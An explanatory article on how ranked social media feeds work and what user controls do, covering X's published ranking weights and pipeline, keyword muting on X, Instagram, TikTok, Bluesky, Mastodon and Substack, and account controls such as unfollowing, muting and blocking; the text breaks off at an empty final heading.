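# User control over ranked social media feeds: muting words, unfollowing, and "show fewer posts" buttons

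## How a ranked feed is built and where a user can intervene

Most social media feeds are ranked separately for each user. Software scores every available post, usually by predicting how the user will react to it, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. The older chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, and needs no prediction. Platforms with ranked feeds give users some influence over the ranking. Users can mute words, unfollow or mute accounts, press a button such as "not interested" or "show fewer posts", choose topics, clear what the system has learned, and, on some services, turn the ranking off.

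These controls often appear close together in the same menu, but they act on different parts of the ranking system, which largely determines what a user can expect from them. Muting a word on X (formerly Twitter) removes matching posts before any scoring. Pressing "not interested" on a post only adds evidence for later predictions, which may not change. X gives outsiders the clearest view of how its ranking works. It is the only major social network to have published parts of its ranking code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

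### The code releases

Twitter first published ranking code on 31 March 2023, about five months after Elon Musk bought the company. Robison (2023) reported in *Fortune* that the release covered portions of the algorithm, and that Musk presented it as radical transparency and as a way to get volunteers to improve the system. CSMaP, a social media research centre at New York University, found that key parameters and the trained models were missing. An explanatory file did give some numbers for how much each predicted reaction counted. Social Media Today listed 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gave −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report.

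X has since replaced that system. It published the new system's code on 20 January 2026, and Musk promised an update every four weeks (PPC Land, 2026). The next major update came on 15 May, according to *X For You Feed Algorithm* (nisalrenuja, 2026). The new system relies on a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, which X adapted from the language model Grok. X (2026) states in the description of the May code that it has removed every hand-engineered feature and lets the model learn what is relevant from each user's history.

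X did not publish the values of the multipliers until August 2026, when it added its model configuration, filters and core ranking details, as TechCrunch reported in a story carried by Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Before then, the description X published with the May version gave the formula without the values, and the code lines reproduced in skills.sh's *X Algorithm Scoring* only name the multipliers. In a statement printed by Social Media Today in August, X said it wanted people to be able to work out for themselves "why they see particular content".

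### Gathering and filtering

When a user opens the For You feed, X first collects candidates, which are posts it might show but has not yet scored. They come from two main services. The first, Thunder, holds recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the user follows. codepointer's *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See* says Thunder covers the last 48 hours. The second, Phoenix, searches the rest of the platform for recommended posts, meaning posts by accounts the user does not follow.

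Phoenix cannot run a full prediction on millions of posts, so it uses a comparison that needs less computation. One neural network turns the user's characteristics and past activity into a list of numbers, and another turns each post into a list of the same length. Phoenix multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and keeps the posts with the largest totals. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, notes that the user's list draws on both recent behaviour and a lasting representation of that user inside the model. Liking different things should therefore influence, but not fully determine, which posts Phoenix finds.

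The same walk-through gives a sense of scale. X gathers a few thousand candidates per request, selects 50 after scoring, and shows 35.

Before scoring candidate posts, X filters out duplicates, old posts, the user's own posts, posts the user has already seen, and subscriber-only posts the user has not paid for. The user controls two more filters, which remove posts containing muted keywords and posts from muted or blocked accounts. All of these filters remove every matching post, however well it would have scored.

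X filters posts again after ranking them, checking the selected posts for deletion, spam, violence and similar problems. The 15 spare posts fill any gaps left by removals. Following an account reduces this filtering, though few users are likely to know that. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X applies 26 fewer checks to a post when the viewer follows its author. The reasoning is that a spam detector does little harm when it wrongly hides a stranger's post, but more when it hides a post the viewer asked to receive.

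### The score

For each remaining candidate, the Phoenix ranking model estimates how likely the user is to take each of many actions. X's May description lists fifteen, including liking, replying, reposting, clicking, watching a video, sharing and following the author. Four are negative: pressing "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. Later counts vary by release and by who is counting. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found about sixty predictions in August. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the commentator Mick counts 31 scores in the early December code.

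X then combines the predictions:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The Σ means "add up over all the actions". A weight is a fixed number that X chooses, positive for actions it wants to encourage and negative for the four that signal dislike. The table compares the August values with the December values that Mick reports. The August values come from *A Like Is Worth 0.5* and from a Business Insider analysis that Social Media Today summarised.

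| Predicted action | August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply | 5 | 20 between mutual followers; ordinary value not stated |
| Copy the post's link | 20 | 20 |
| Send the post by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Press "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | −59 (rounded) | −58.8 |
| Block the author | −31 (rounded) | −31.2 |
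| Report the post | −234 | −234 |

Suppose the model gives a user a 10% chance of liking a post, a 2% chance of replying and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, and suppose every other action has a probability of zero. With the August weights, the score is

(0.10 × 0.5) + (0.02 × 5) + (0.0001 × −234) = 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.0234 ≈ 0.127

If the chance of a report rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 and nothing else changes, the last term becomes −0.234 and the score falls to −0.084. The post was a reasonable candidate before, but X would now place it below everything with a positive score, even though the user is still a hundred times more likely to like it than to report it.

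The same arithmetic applies to the milder "not interested" button. If the predicted chance of a report is zero, a predicted chance of "not interested" above about 0.35%, or one in 288, is enough to cancel the 0.15 that the like and the reply contribute. The negative weights are therefore large enough for modest changes in prediction to greatly affect a post's score, but they don't show whether a user's button presses actually produce such changes.

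These weights multiply predictions about what the person looking at the feed will do, not counts of what other people have done. Reports are rare, so their predicted probabilities are tiny, and a small weight would leave them with no influence. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* uses this to explain why one report does not cancel 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), as a claim that spread after the August release had it. The paper also points to a long comment in X's code that says the same.

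Other people's behaviour can still matter, though each report does not lower a post's score by a fixed amount for everyone. Past reports may affect how X trains its model, or reach its moderation systems, neither of which the formula covers. Codepointer adds that the model may receive a post's current engagement figures, so the same post could get a different prediction at 500 likes than at 100.

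X also changes the weights often. Mick traces the "not interested" weight from −43.2 in August through −47.52, −52.272 and −53.07 to −55.72 in early December, and describes this as a larger penalty. The penalty grew by 29% in absolute terms but shrank relative to likes, whose weight X raised by 42% over the same period. A predicted "not interested" offset about 86 equally probable likes in August and about 79 in December. The penalty did grow relative to link copies, direct messages and follows, whose weights didn't change. Any single figure for how much weight a platform gives negative feedback therefore needs a date and a comparison.

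### After the sum

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes five adjustments that X makes, in order, to turn the weighted sum into the final score. Several of them affect what a user's controls can achieve.

X first maps all negative scores to a narrow range just above zero. Posts in that range keep their relative order and rank below every post with a non-negative score. This step doesn't remove them, but they will seldom appear because there are thousands of candidates for 50 places.

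X then gives newcomers some exposure. In the August code, it could lift one little-seen post from a small account to around fifteenth or sixteenth place, regardless of its ordinary rank. Some of what a user sees is therefore an experiment, and its position is weak evidence of the user's tastes.

X then reduces the scores of additional posts by the same author. An author's highest-placed post keeps its full score, the next keeps 62.5%, the next 43.75% and the one after that about 34%, with a minimum of 25%. The figures fit the formula 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ, where k is the number of that author's posts already counted. In the worked example, a post that scored 0.127 would drop to about 0.055 if it were its author's third.

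A further multiplier of 0.75 applies to posts from accounts the user does not follow, which would bring the example down to 0.095. Replies and reposts by followed accounts get the same reduction.

The last step reorders the top of the list, balancing score against variety to avoid near-duplicates. X then adds advertisements, account suggestions and the occasional survey, and may move ordinary posts so that advertisements appear next to suitable ones.

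Refreshing X immediately after using a control may give a misleading test of whether it works. X stores up to 750 scored candidate posts for three minutes, and a refresh within that time can reuse them without running retrieval or prediction again. A user who presses "not interested" and refreshes at once may therefore see posts ranked by scores that the system computed before the press.

### Explicit and implicit feedback

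The predictions are based on records of what people have done, some of which are better evidence than others of what people want. Explicit feedback is an action someone takes to state a preference, such as pressing "not interested". Implicit feedback is behaviour from which the system infers a preference, such as watching a video to the end or pausing over a post. Much activity falls between the two, including likes, which usually express approval, and replies, which might express any reaction.

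The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, analysed the 2023 formula and concluded that Twitter appeared not to use implicit signals, such as a prediction of whether a user would pause over a tweet. The Institute approved, because people slow down for material they would never choose to endorse. However, the formula did include a similar signal, giving a weight of 10 to the predicted chance that a user would open a conversation and stay at least two minutes. By August 2026, X was counting predicted pauses directly, adding 0.004 to a post's score for each second. A predicted ten-second pause therefore adds only 0.04, as much as an 8% chance of a like.

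Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said in August 2026 that the company's reply prediction had been the largest cause of people seeing "ragebait", posts that provoke anger to get a response. "Angry replies were causing people to see more of that content," Bier wrote in a post that 404 Media (2026) quoted. X responded by giving the reply prediction extra weight for friends' posts, which by Bier's account cut ragebait roughly tenfold. Bier called the change a "15x boost", but *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a smaller increase, a bonus of 15 added to the usual weight of 5, and only for original posts between people who follow each other.

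The system cannot directly detect why a user replies to a post, so arguing with an unwelcome post can count in its favour. The Knight Institute saw the heavy negative weights as a partial remedy because they let users improve their feeds by taking a little time to indicate what they do not want, but it would have preferred more explicit and intuitive controls.

### Four places to intervene

A user can set a rule that removes posts, change which accounts supply posts, send a signal that may alter predictions, or change or switch off the ranking itself.

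Word mutes are the clearest example of removing posts by rule. X applies them before scoring, so a post containing a muted word disappears even if the model would have ranked it highly. Mutes only remove posts that contain the listed words, and it is hard to cover a subject with a list of words. They also have very little effect on the rest of the feed. The ranking model scores each post independently, so removing some doesn't change its predictions for the others, and the next posts in line move up. X's description also doesn't list muting a word among the actions the model predicts. Based on the published formula, muting the name of an illness doesn't lower the user's predicted interest in posts that discuss the illness in other words.

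X's pipeline applies account mutes and blocks at the same stage as word mutes, and just as strictly. Unlike with word mutes, the model also predicts whether a user will mute or block an account. Muting an account therefore removes its posts by rule, and may also help the model predict which other authors the user would want to mute.

Unfollowing an account on X removes its posts from the set that Thunder returns. Phoenix can still find those posts in its search of the wider platform, and they can then appear as recommended posts, subject to the 0.75 multiplier and stricter visibility checks. Unfollowing therefore makes a user less likely to see the account's posts, while muting or blocking the account keeps out posts from both sources.

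The "not interested" button sends what engineers would call a soft signal, which changes a post's predicted score without guaranteeing that the post goes away. X has to record the press, the record has to reach the model, the model has to raise its estimate that the user will reject similar posts, and that estimate, multiplied by −55.72, has to outweigh the positive part of the score. The model also has to determine which posts count as similar, so a user who is tired of one football club may instead see fewer posts about football in general, or about one journalist. This flexibility also allows a soft signal to affect posts that contain none of the words a user would have thought to mute. Researchers have audited several platforms to measure how much these buttons change the feed, and their audits are better evidence of the effect than any published weight.

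The remaining option is to change the ranking. Choosing topics changes which posts the system gathers and what information it has about the user, and the May version of X's code includes followed topics and a topic-based source of candidate posts. A reset is meant to discard what the system has learned. A chronological feed does not use the score, though users may need to check that their feed is chronological. X's Following tab was chronological until November 2025. X then began using Grok to sort it by predicted engagement, according to PostEverywhere, a company that sells social media tools. Musk said that the unfiltered chronological version would remain available.

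### What the code leaves out

X's releases make it fairly clear that word mutes apply before scoring and that "not interested" works through scoring. They are much less useful for estimating the size of an effect, because X has not published the ranking model's training data or the live model itself. The working model included in the May release is a miniature with two layers. X also has not published the details of how it assembles each user's history of actions, the instructions it gives the Grok-based system that labels posts, or several of the thresholds at which its safety rules take effect.

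The gap in the action history matters most for user control. Although the weight on a predicted "not interested" is public, nobody outside the company can use the code to calculate how far one press of the button moves the prediction, how widely the change applies, or how long it lasts.

Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, considered the 2026 code less transparent than it might seem. He pointed out that earlier versions openly showed a preference for Musk's own posts, whereas a transformer now controls the selection. A similar preference could now be in the model's learned parameters, and reading the surrounding code would not reveal it. The researchers Engadget interviewed about the January release also doubted that it would help anyone trying to understand how X works. X later disclosed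 its weights, which addressed part of the complaint but not the part about the model.

Other companies publish less. Meta, for instance, explains Facebook's Feed in prose, as a mix of "connected content" from a person's existing ties and posts from people they may not yet know. Other ranked feeds probably have the same broad stages, since any service with millions of posts has to narrow them down before it can score them carefully. But a control with the same name may not act at the same stage. A "mute" on another platform could be a hard filter, as it is on X, or a strong signal to the ranking system, and users can't tell which from the label.

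## Muting words and phrases

Where platforms treat word mutes as hard filters, they are the most predictable of the feed controls, because their effect doesn't depend on the ranking system's predictions. They still vary between these platforms, which differ considerably in what they count as a match and which parts of the service they check.

### How software matches a word

Matching muted words to posts involves many small decisions, as code for the social network Bluesky shows. *bsky-sdk 0.1.24* is a third-party version of Bluesky's developer tools, so its routine for muted words may differ from the one in Bluesky's own app. The routine checks the muted words one at a time, ignoring capitalization. It skips a word if the mute has expired, or if the user has exempted followed accounts and follows the author. Otherwise, it compares the word with the post's hashtags and then with the text,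 unless the user chose to mute hashtags only.

To check a post, the software splits the text at spaces and strips the punctuation from both ends of each piece. A mute on "cat" catches "cat!" and "(cat)" but not "category". If a piece has punctuation inside it, the software also checks it with that punctuation removed, to catch "c.a.t", and checks each part separately, to catch "cat-sitting".

A mute on "cat" also matches "cat's", because the apostrophe splits it into "cat" and "s", but it misses the plural "cats". A user who wants to avoid both the singular and the plural has to list both.

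Phrases follow a looser rule. If the muted entry contains a space or a punctuation mark, the software searches for that exact run of characters anywhere in the post. Muting "art show" hides posts that contain "art show" or "art shows", but it also hides a post recommending "smart shows" on television.

The code also searches for single characters, including simple emoji, anywhere in the text. A mute on the chicken-leg emoji therefore works even when the emoji is attached to the end of a word. The code finds emoji made of several characters, such as a thumbs-up with a chosen skin tone, only when they stand apart from other words and emoji.

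Splitting at spaces works badly in languages that don't put spaces between words. Discourse, a forum program, lets administrators list words for it to watch for. It never found the Chinese word for "test" inside an ordinary Chinese sentence until its developers made it treat characters from Chinese, Thai and several other scripts as word boundaries.

Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, faced the same problem in 2017. In *Allow keywords to match either substrings or whole words*, Yip (2017) argued that a feature that failed in some languages was unacceptable, especially as Japanese speakers were probably the largest group on Mastodon. The change let users match either whole words or any run of characters. Mastodon now matches any run of characters by default, so a filter for "cat" also hides posts containing "education" unless the user turns on "whole word".

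The Bluesky code searches posts in Japanese, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Vietnamese for the muted characters anywhere in the text, rather than matching whole words. However, it relies on the first language listed for the post, so a Japanese post labelled as English gets whole-word matching and will usually escape the filter.

### Where a mute applies

According to X's *How to use advanced muting options*, muting a word removes it from the home timeline, replies to posts, and notifications, including those sent by text message and email. X also promises not to recommend posts containing the word. Muting ignores capitalization, and muting "unicorn" also mutes "#unicorn". Users can apply a mute to the home timeline, notifications or both. Only the notification mute can be limited to people they don't follow.

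On X, users who have turned on notifications for an account's posts still get them even when a post contains a muted word. Muting a username with its @ sign hides posts that mention the account, but not the account's own posts.

It is less clear whether mutes apply to search. In 2020, Twitter's *How to use advanced muting options* warned users that they would still see muted words in search results. X's current version no longer has that warning, but it doesn't list search among the places where mutes apply, and it doesn't mention advertisements. A user who needs to avoid a subject can't safely assume that a mute covers search results or advertisements.

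Instagram's filter is much narrower. According to the May 2024 version of Instagram's help page, it applies only to suggested posts, Instagram's name for recommended posts. The filter checks only captions and hashtags, so a muted word in the comments has no effect. Hashtags have to match exactly, so muting "meat" would not hide a post just because it is tagged "#meatlovers". The filter does not affect suggested posts on the Instagram website. In the app, it can take up to 24 hours to start working, so refreshing straight away is a poor test of whether it works, as with "not interested" on X.

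Meta's *User Control*, updated in March 2026, still describes the filter as hiding suggested content. Its example is a vegetarian who mutes "meat", "steak", "carnivore diet" and the chicken-leg emoji. That user would still see friends' posts about steak. Limiting the filter to suggested content makes some sense as a default, since people generally choose whom to follow, but it doesn't help someone who wants to avoid only one subject a friend posts about. Muting the friend's account would hide their other posts too.

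Mastodon gives users the most detailed choice of where a filter applies. Its five settings cover the home feed and lists, notifications, public timelines, conversations, and profiles. The filter checks a post's text, content warnings, media descriptions, and poll options. It usually runs in the user's app or browser, so switching it off brings the hidden posts back. But with the "hide completely" setting, the server never delivers those posts to the user's home feed or notifications.

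Bluesky also leaves filtering to the app. According to Bluesky's *Moderation API*, a page for developers, an app receives each post, checks it against the user's preferences and can then remove it or put it behind a cover. The page does not specify whether the app removes or covers a post with a muted word. All Things How's *How to moderate your feed on Bluesky* lists users' options, including muting hashtags only and exempting followed accounts.

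TikTok's filter applies to its recommendations. TikTok's *More ways to discover new content and creators you love* (2025) says the filter will restrict content containing any keyword on the user's list, whereas topic settings only change how often a topic appears. TikTok also planned to double the list's limit to 200 words. It reported that people had used the filters to remove more than 200 million words from feeds, which suggests wide use but is hard to interpret without knowing how many people or videos the figure covers.

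Substack, a newsletter service with a social feed, added word muting on 14 October 2026. Substack's *You told us you wanted more control over your feed* (2026) says users can mute keywords and phrases, but does not explain how matching works, where a mute applies or how long it lasts.

The table summarises these rules. The Bluesky row combines the matching code in *bsky-sdk 0.1.24* with the options that All Things How lists.

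| Platform | What counts as a match | Where the filter applies | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Words (with or without #), phrases, usernames, emoji | Home timeline, replies, notifications, recommendations | 24 hours, 7 days, 30 days or forever |
| Instagram | Words, phrases and emoji in captions; exact hashtags | Suggested posts in the app | No expiry option described |
| TikTok | Listed keywords and, optionally, similar words | For You feed | Not given in the 2025 announcement |
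| Bluesky | Whole words, phrases, emoji and hashtags, or hashtags only | Feeds, with an option to exempt followed accounts | 24 hours, 7 days, 30 days or forever |
| Mastodon | Any run of characters, or whole words only | Any of five places the user selects | Optional expiry date |
| Substack | Keywords and phrases; no further detail at launch | Feed | Not given at launch |

Expiry dates suit subjects that matter for a limited time, such as an election or the ending of a television series. Mutes on X last forever by default, so a word someone muted because of one week's news may still be hiding posts years later. Mastodon keeps expired filters in the user's list, where the user can reactivate them with a new date.

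### What gets through and what disappears by mistake

People usually mute a word to avoid a subject, but someone who mutes "election" will still see posts about ballots, polling or individual candidates. Ordinary misspellings also get through unless the filter accounts for them.

Deliberate misspellings are harder to filter. Some people write "unalive" instead of "kill", or replace letters with symbols, because they expect a platform's moderation system to remove or demote posts containing the plain word. Their posts also get past other users' filters, though they may not intend this. If a user mutes "cat", the Bluesky code catches "c.a.t" because removing the dots leaves "cat", but it misses "c@t" because removing the symbol leaves "ct". The user can add "c@t" to the list after seeing it, but then has to do the same for the next variation.

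A text filter can also miss a muted word that appears in a screenshot or photograph or is spoken in a video. Mastodon's filter can catch such a post if the person who posted it included the word in a description of the image. Instagram's can catch it if the word is in the caption or a hashtag. A platform could use software to transcribe speech and read the text in images, then check the results against the user's list, but TikTok didn't specify in its announcement whether its filter does this. That omission is significant for a video service because a caption may reveal little about what the video contains.

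X lets people mute words in any language it supports, but a mute on "election" matches only that spelling, not the Spanish "elecciones". Bilingual users therefore have to mute a word in each language they read.

Filters can also hide posts the user would have wanted. Muting "Turkey" to avoid political news also hides turkey recipes, because matching ignores capitals. Muting the name of an illness can hide posts about recovering from it. IFTAS, an organisation that supports moderators on Mastodon and similar networks, advises caution with word filters in any language because of these unintended consequences.

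Users are likely to notice only some of these errors. They see the unwanted posts that get through and can add more words in response, but there is usually no sign when a filter removes a post they would have welcomed. People who respond to what they notice will therefore tend to add words and rarely remove them, even if their lists already hide many harmless posts.

### Precision and recall

The standard measures of these two kinds of error are recall and precision. Recall is the share of posts on the unwanted topic that the filter hides, and precision is the share of hidden posts that are on the topic. A filter can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, hiding every post would give perfect recall but poor precision.

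In an invented example, a feed would contain 1,000 posts without the filter, 100 of them about the topic the user wants to avoid. The filter hides 55 of those 100 and 15 posts about other things.

Recall = 55 ÷ 100 = 55%

Precision = 55 ÷ (55 + 15) ≈ 79%

That leaves 930 posts, of which 45 are on the topic, so the topic has fallen from 10% of the feed to about 4.8%. If the platform fills the gaps with posts from the same mix and filters those too, someone who scrolls through 1,000 posts will see about 48 on the topic instead of 100. This may be a worthwhile improvement for someone who is bored with the topic, but it is much less help to someone who finds even one such post upsetting.

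Precision also depends on how common the topic is. In the example, the filter wrongly hides 15 of the 900 unrelated posts, or about 1.7%. If the same filter ran with the same error rates on a feed where only 10 posts in 1,000 were on the topic, it would hide on average 5.5 posts on the topic and 16.5 others, so its precision would fall to 25%. Ambiguous words are therefore a bigger problem for someone trying to avoid a topic that seldom appears.

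Measuring recall on a real platform would require a list of all the posts a user would have seen without the filter, with a judgement about whether each one was on the topic. Measuring precision would require a list of the hidden posts. A platform can assemble both lists fairly easily, but outside researchers would have a harder time because most of these filters give the user no record of what they removed. Researchers could run two similar sock-puppet accounts, one with the filter and one without. The feeds would also differ for other reasons, so they would need many pairs of accounts for a reliable estimate.

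### How people write filters

The errors also depend on how people choose their words. Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Pilot*, built a version of Bluesky that let people write their own rules for a feed. Users could require or exclude posts with a given keyword or author, and could also give keywords positive or negative weights that moved posts up or down without removing any. Clicking a word in a post opened a small editor with that word filled in. Seven people recruited through university Slack groups each spent about an hour building feeds on subjects they cared about while thinking aloud.

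Participants treated filters as firm rules and weights as matters of degree. One preferred filters because their effect was "binary". Another avoided filters for the same reason, fearing they would miss something, and used weights almost exclusively. Most participants used both. The major platforms do not offer weighted words, so a user with mild feelings about a subject has to choose between hiding every matching post and hiding none.

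Participants almost always created exclusion filters straight after seeing a post they didn't want. This saves people from having to remember a word later, but it also ties the filter to the vocabulary of a single post, so it is likely to miss unwanted posts that use different words. Participants put more thought into positive filters. One participant narrowed a science feed with "education", then added "student" to widen it again and found unexpected relevant posts.

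Some participants could describe what they wanted in a sentence but couldn't find a keyword for it. This problem is more basic than forgetting a synonym, because a longer list of muted words wouldn't solve it. Someone tired of boastful posts about work, for example, would struggle to name words that appear only in those posts.

The study had seven participants, all from university groups, so it can't show how common these habits are. An interviewer also demonstrated every control at the start, so the study doesn't show how often people would think of writing a filter on their own. It does offer a plausible explanation of how filters end up with gaps.

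Goyal and colleagues later tested an expanded version with ten people and identified a problem that builds up over time, which they call "preference debt". Quick reactions are stored as rules, and as the rules' effects combine, they can stop matching what the person wants. Expiry dates on muted words would help, as would showing how many posts each word had recently hidden.

### Filters that match meaning

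Newer filters use AI to try to catch posts that the listed words would miss. TikTok's "Smart Keyword Filters", announced in June 2025, add similar words, such as synonyms, to the keywords a user enters. According to Engadget's *TikTok is making it easier to control what is (and isn't) in your 'For You' feed*, if a user filters "remodeling", the app may add "renovations". The app may also add alternative spellings such as "c@t". *Control your scroll*, a guide from the New Zealand online safety organisation Netsafe, also mentions slang variations.

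A longer list catches the forgotten synonym and at least some coded spellings, but it will generally hide more unrelated posts as well. If the added words raise the number of hidden posts on the topic from 55 to 80 in the invented feed of 1,000 posts, and the number of other hidden posts from 15 to 60, recall rises to 80% and the topic falls to about 2.3% of the feed. Precision drops to 57%, and the user loses four times as many unrelated posts as before. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how badly the user wants to avoid the topic, which the system cannot measure directly.

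For this reason it matters that TikTok shows users the words it has added. Someone who muted "remodeling" can see "renovations" on the list and decide whether it belongs there. At launch, however, users could not remove individual added words, though TikTok planned to allow this in the following months. TikTok also expected the filter to become more precise as more people used it, but its announcement gave no figures for precision or recall.

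A language model can use the whole post, rather than a list of words, to detect whether it is about a muted subject. It can distinguish Turkey the country from turkey the bird, and recognise a post about an election that uses none of the expected words. It can also work across languages, and if it handles images and audio, it could cover screenshots and speech. Substack has adopted something close to this for replies, though not for the feed. The owner of a publication writes standards in ordinary prose, and automatic moderation hides replies that break them. By default, it exempts paid subscribers and accounts the owner follows.

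Analysing whole posts takes far more computation than comparing words. The amount depends largely on whether the platform can reuse results across users. It can classify each post once under common headings such as politics or football, then apply the label for everyone who has muted that heading. But if a user mutes a personal description, such as "boastful posts about work", the platform has to judge posts separately for that user. Judging all of X's few thousand candidates against one user's description would take a lot of computation. Judging only the 50 that X selects would take much less, but the feed could run short of posts if many of them matched the description and were removed.

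Judging whole posts also introduces new errors. The model may misclassify a joke, or treat a passing mention as the subject of the post. People also disagree about many cases, such as whether a photograph of a politician's dog counts as politics. These mistakes are harder for a user to correct than those of a word list. If a mute on "art show" hides a post about television, the user can find the cause and delete the entry, but a model's decision may not depend on any single word.

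Goyal and colleagues combined language models with fixed rules in the expanded version of Pilot. The models inferred the topics of posts and turned written requests into proposed rules, which the user could accept, edit or reject. Fixed rules then filtered and ranked the posts, and the models did not score them. The topic labels could still be wrong, but users could see which rule had affected a post and change it.

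## Unfollowing, muting, blocking and snoozing accounts

Someone who can't find the right words to mute may still know which accounts post the unwanted material. Account controls don't require a list of spellings, and they work on screenshots and videos as well as text. But they also remove everything else the account posts. A user who mutes a cousin to avoid his views on football also loses the photos of his children.

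### What each control removes

The table gives the usual behaviour of each control, though details vary by platform.

| Control | What it removes | Can the other person tell? | How long it lasts | Reposts and recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfollow | The account's posts from the followed part of the feed | No notice, but their follower list changes | Until the user follows again | Posts can return both ways |
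| Mute | The account's posts from the feed | No | Until the user lifts it, or an end date on some platforms | Usually stops recommendations; reposts vary |
| Snooze | The account's posts from the feed | No | A set time, such as 30 days on Facebook | Varies |
| Block | The account's posts, plus its replies and messages to the user | Often, by visiting the user's profile | Until the user lifts it | Usually stops recommendations; reposts vary |
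| "Don't recommend this account" | Recommended posts from the account | No | Usually no stated end | Meant to stop recommendations only |
| Mute a community | Posts in one group, whoever wrote them | No | Until the user lifts it | Members' posts elsewhere still appear |

Unfollowing works differently on Facebook, which separates friendship from following. A user can unfollow a friend and stay friends, and the friend's list of friends does not change.

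On X, an unfollowed account can still return as a recommendation, but a muted one can't.

Reposts complicate muting because they involve two accounts. If a user mutes someone and a friend then reposts that person, the platform has to decide whether the mute applies. Mastodon hides the repost, along with other people's posts that mention the muted account. Mastodon and X also let users turn off a friend's reposts while still seeing the friend's own posts.

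Blocking also restricts what the other person can do, so it is hard to hide. Bluesky makes blocks public but keeps mutes private. Since November 2024, X has let blocked accounts read the public posts of the person who blocked them, though they still can't reply. Blocking therefore suits someone who wants to stop unwanted contact better than someone who only wants a quieter feed.

"Don't recommend this account" is for accounts the user never followed. Unwanted recommendations may still appear after someone uses it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found in 2022 that YouTube's version prevented fewer than half of them. Reddit lets users mute a community, which is broader than muting one person, but other communities on the same subject can still appear.

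Muting or blocking someone may also affect what other people see. Social Media Today wrote that mutes and blocks could reduce an author's reach under X's January 2026 code, and that some users objected because people circulate block lists aimed at particular posters. Because X's scores are based on predictions about the viewer, a block list could reduce an author's reach only indirectly, for example through the model's training.

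### Why the subject keeps coming back

All these controls remove sources, and a subject usually has many. In an invented example, a feed of 1,000 posts includes 100 on a topic the user wants to avoid, and 60 of those come from accounts the user doesn't follow. Unfollowing every followed account that posts on the topic can remove only the other 40:

Largest possible reduction = 100% − 60% = 40%

The real reduction would probably be smaller. The feed now has 960 posts, 60 of them on the topic. If the platform fills the gaps with the same mix, the user sees about 63 posts on the topic in every 1,000, a reduction of 37.5%. Muting the followed accounts would keep them from returning as recommendations, but it wouldn't remove the original 60 posts. The user would have to mute the accounts that posted those too, and the platform might then recommend posts on the topic from other accounts the user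 doesn't follow.

Unfollowing also leaves the user's engagement history in place. According to Social Media Today, the January version of X's system predicted a user's interests from the last 128 posts they had engaged with. Someone who unfollowed a football writer after weeks of liking their posts could expect to see other football writers until newer activity replaced those likes.

Muting an account also leaves other people's posts about it in the feed. In *The Elite Effect*, a field experiment on X, Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues (2026) used a custom app to hide political leaders' posts from one group of participants. For another group, the app also hid posts that mentioned those leaders. Muting a politician on X resembles only the first treatment, and a user would need to mute words as well to approximate the second. Hiding only the leaders' own posts may still be worthwhile, since Jaidka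 and colleagues report that blocking leaders made people less susceptible to misinformation and less likely to share content from low-credibility sources.

### How much of the feed comes from strangers

The size of the limit depends on how much of a feed is recommended posts. Some of the best public evidence comes from an antitrust case in which the US Federal Trade Commission accused Meta of monopolising social networking. Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta in November 2025, and wrote in his *Memorandum Opinion* that the wall between social networking and social media had "broken down".

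SpaceDaily reported the court's finding that Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, viewing content from friends. The figures are for January 2025, according to Reason Foundation's *Federal Trade Commission fails to convince judge that Meta monopolizes social media*. A decade earlier, people who opened these apps found updates from friends. Now they are more likely to "scroll through AI-recommended content" and send some of it to friends privately, Judge Boasberg wrote in a passage quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Key excerpts Meta wins bout with FTC over Instagram WhatsApp deals*.

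The figures of 83% for Facebook and 93% for Instagram are better treated as upper limits on the share of viewing time that goes to recommended posts. They may include time spent on posts from a newspaper or singer the user follows, which are neither posts from friends nor recommendations. They also cover the whole app, including its video sections. The share of posts that are recommended may be different, because a video can take much longer to view than a photograph.

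On these figures, unfollowing friends would still do little to reduce how much a user sees of a topic. If friends' posts made up the same share of viewing time for that topic as for Instagram overall, unfollowing every friend who posted about it would cut the time the user spent on it by about 7%.

Evidence for other platforms is less precise. Twitter's engineers said in March 2023 that about half of the posts in the average For You feed came from accounts the user didn't follow, but X has since replaced that system. Reason Foundation describes TikTok and YouTube as even more reliant on recommendations than Meta's apps. Older advice about tidying a feed may be less useful now that feeds contain more recommendations. A few years ago, people could nearly empty their Facebook feed with Unfollow Everything, a browser extension that unfollowed every friend, page and group, but recommended posts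 could now fill much of the space.

Users who would prefer a feed of accounts they chose can't necessarily ask for one. Instagram extended its topic controls to the main feed in June 2026, but Bell (2026) reported in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that people could use them to adjust which subjects Instagram recommended, but not to request more posts from accounts they follow.

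Recommendations also influence whom people follow. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid X users in the United States to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, 11.7% of those assigned to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among people who started on the ranked feed, switching to the chronological feed made almost no difference to this figure. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that people keep following accounts they found through the ranked feed. Someone reviewing their follow list may therefore find accounts they followed because the ranked feed showed them.

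### Paying people to unfollow

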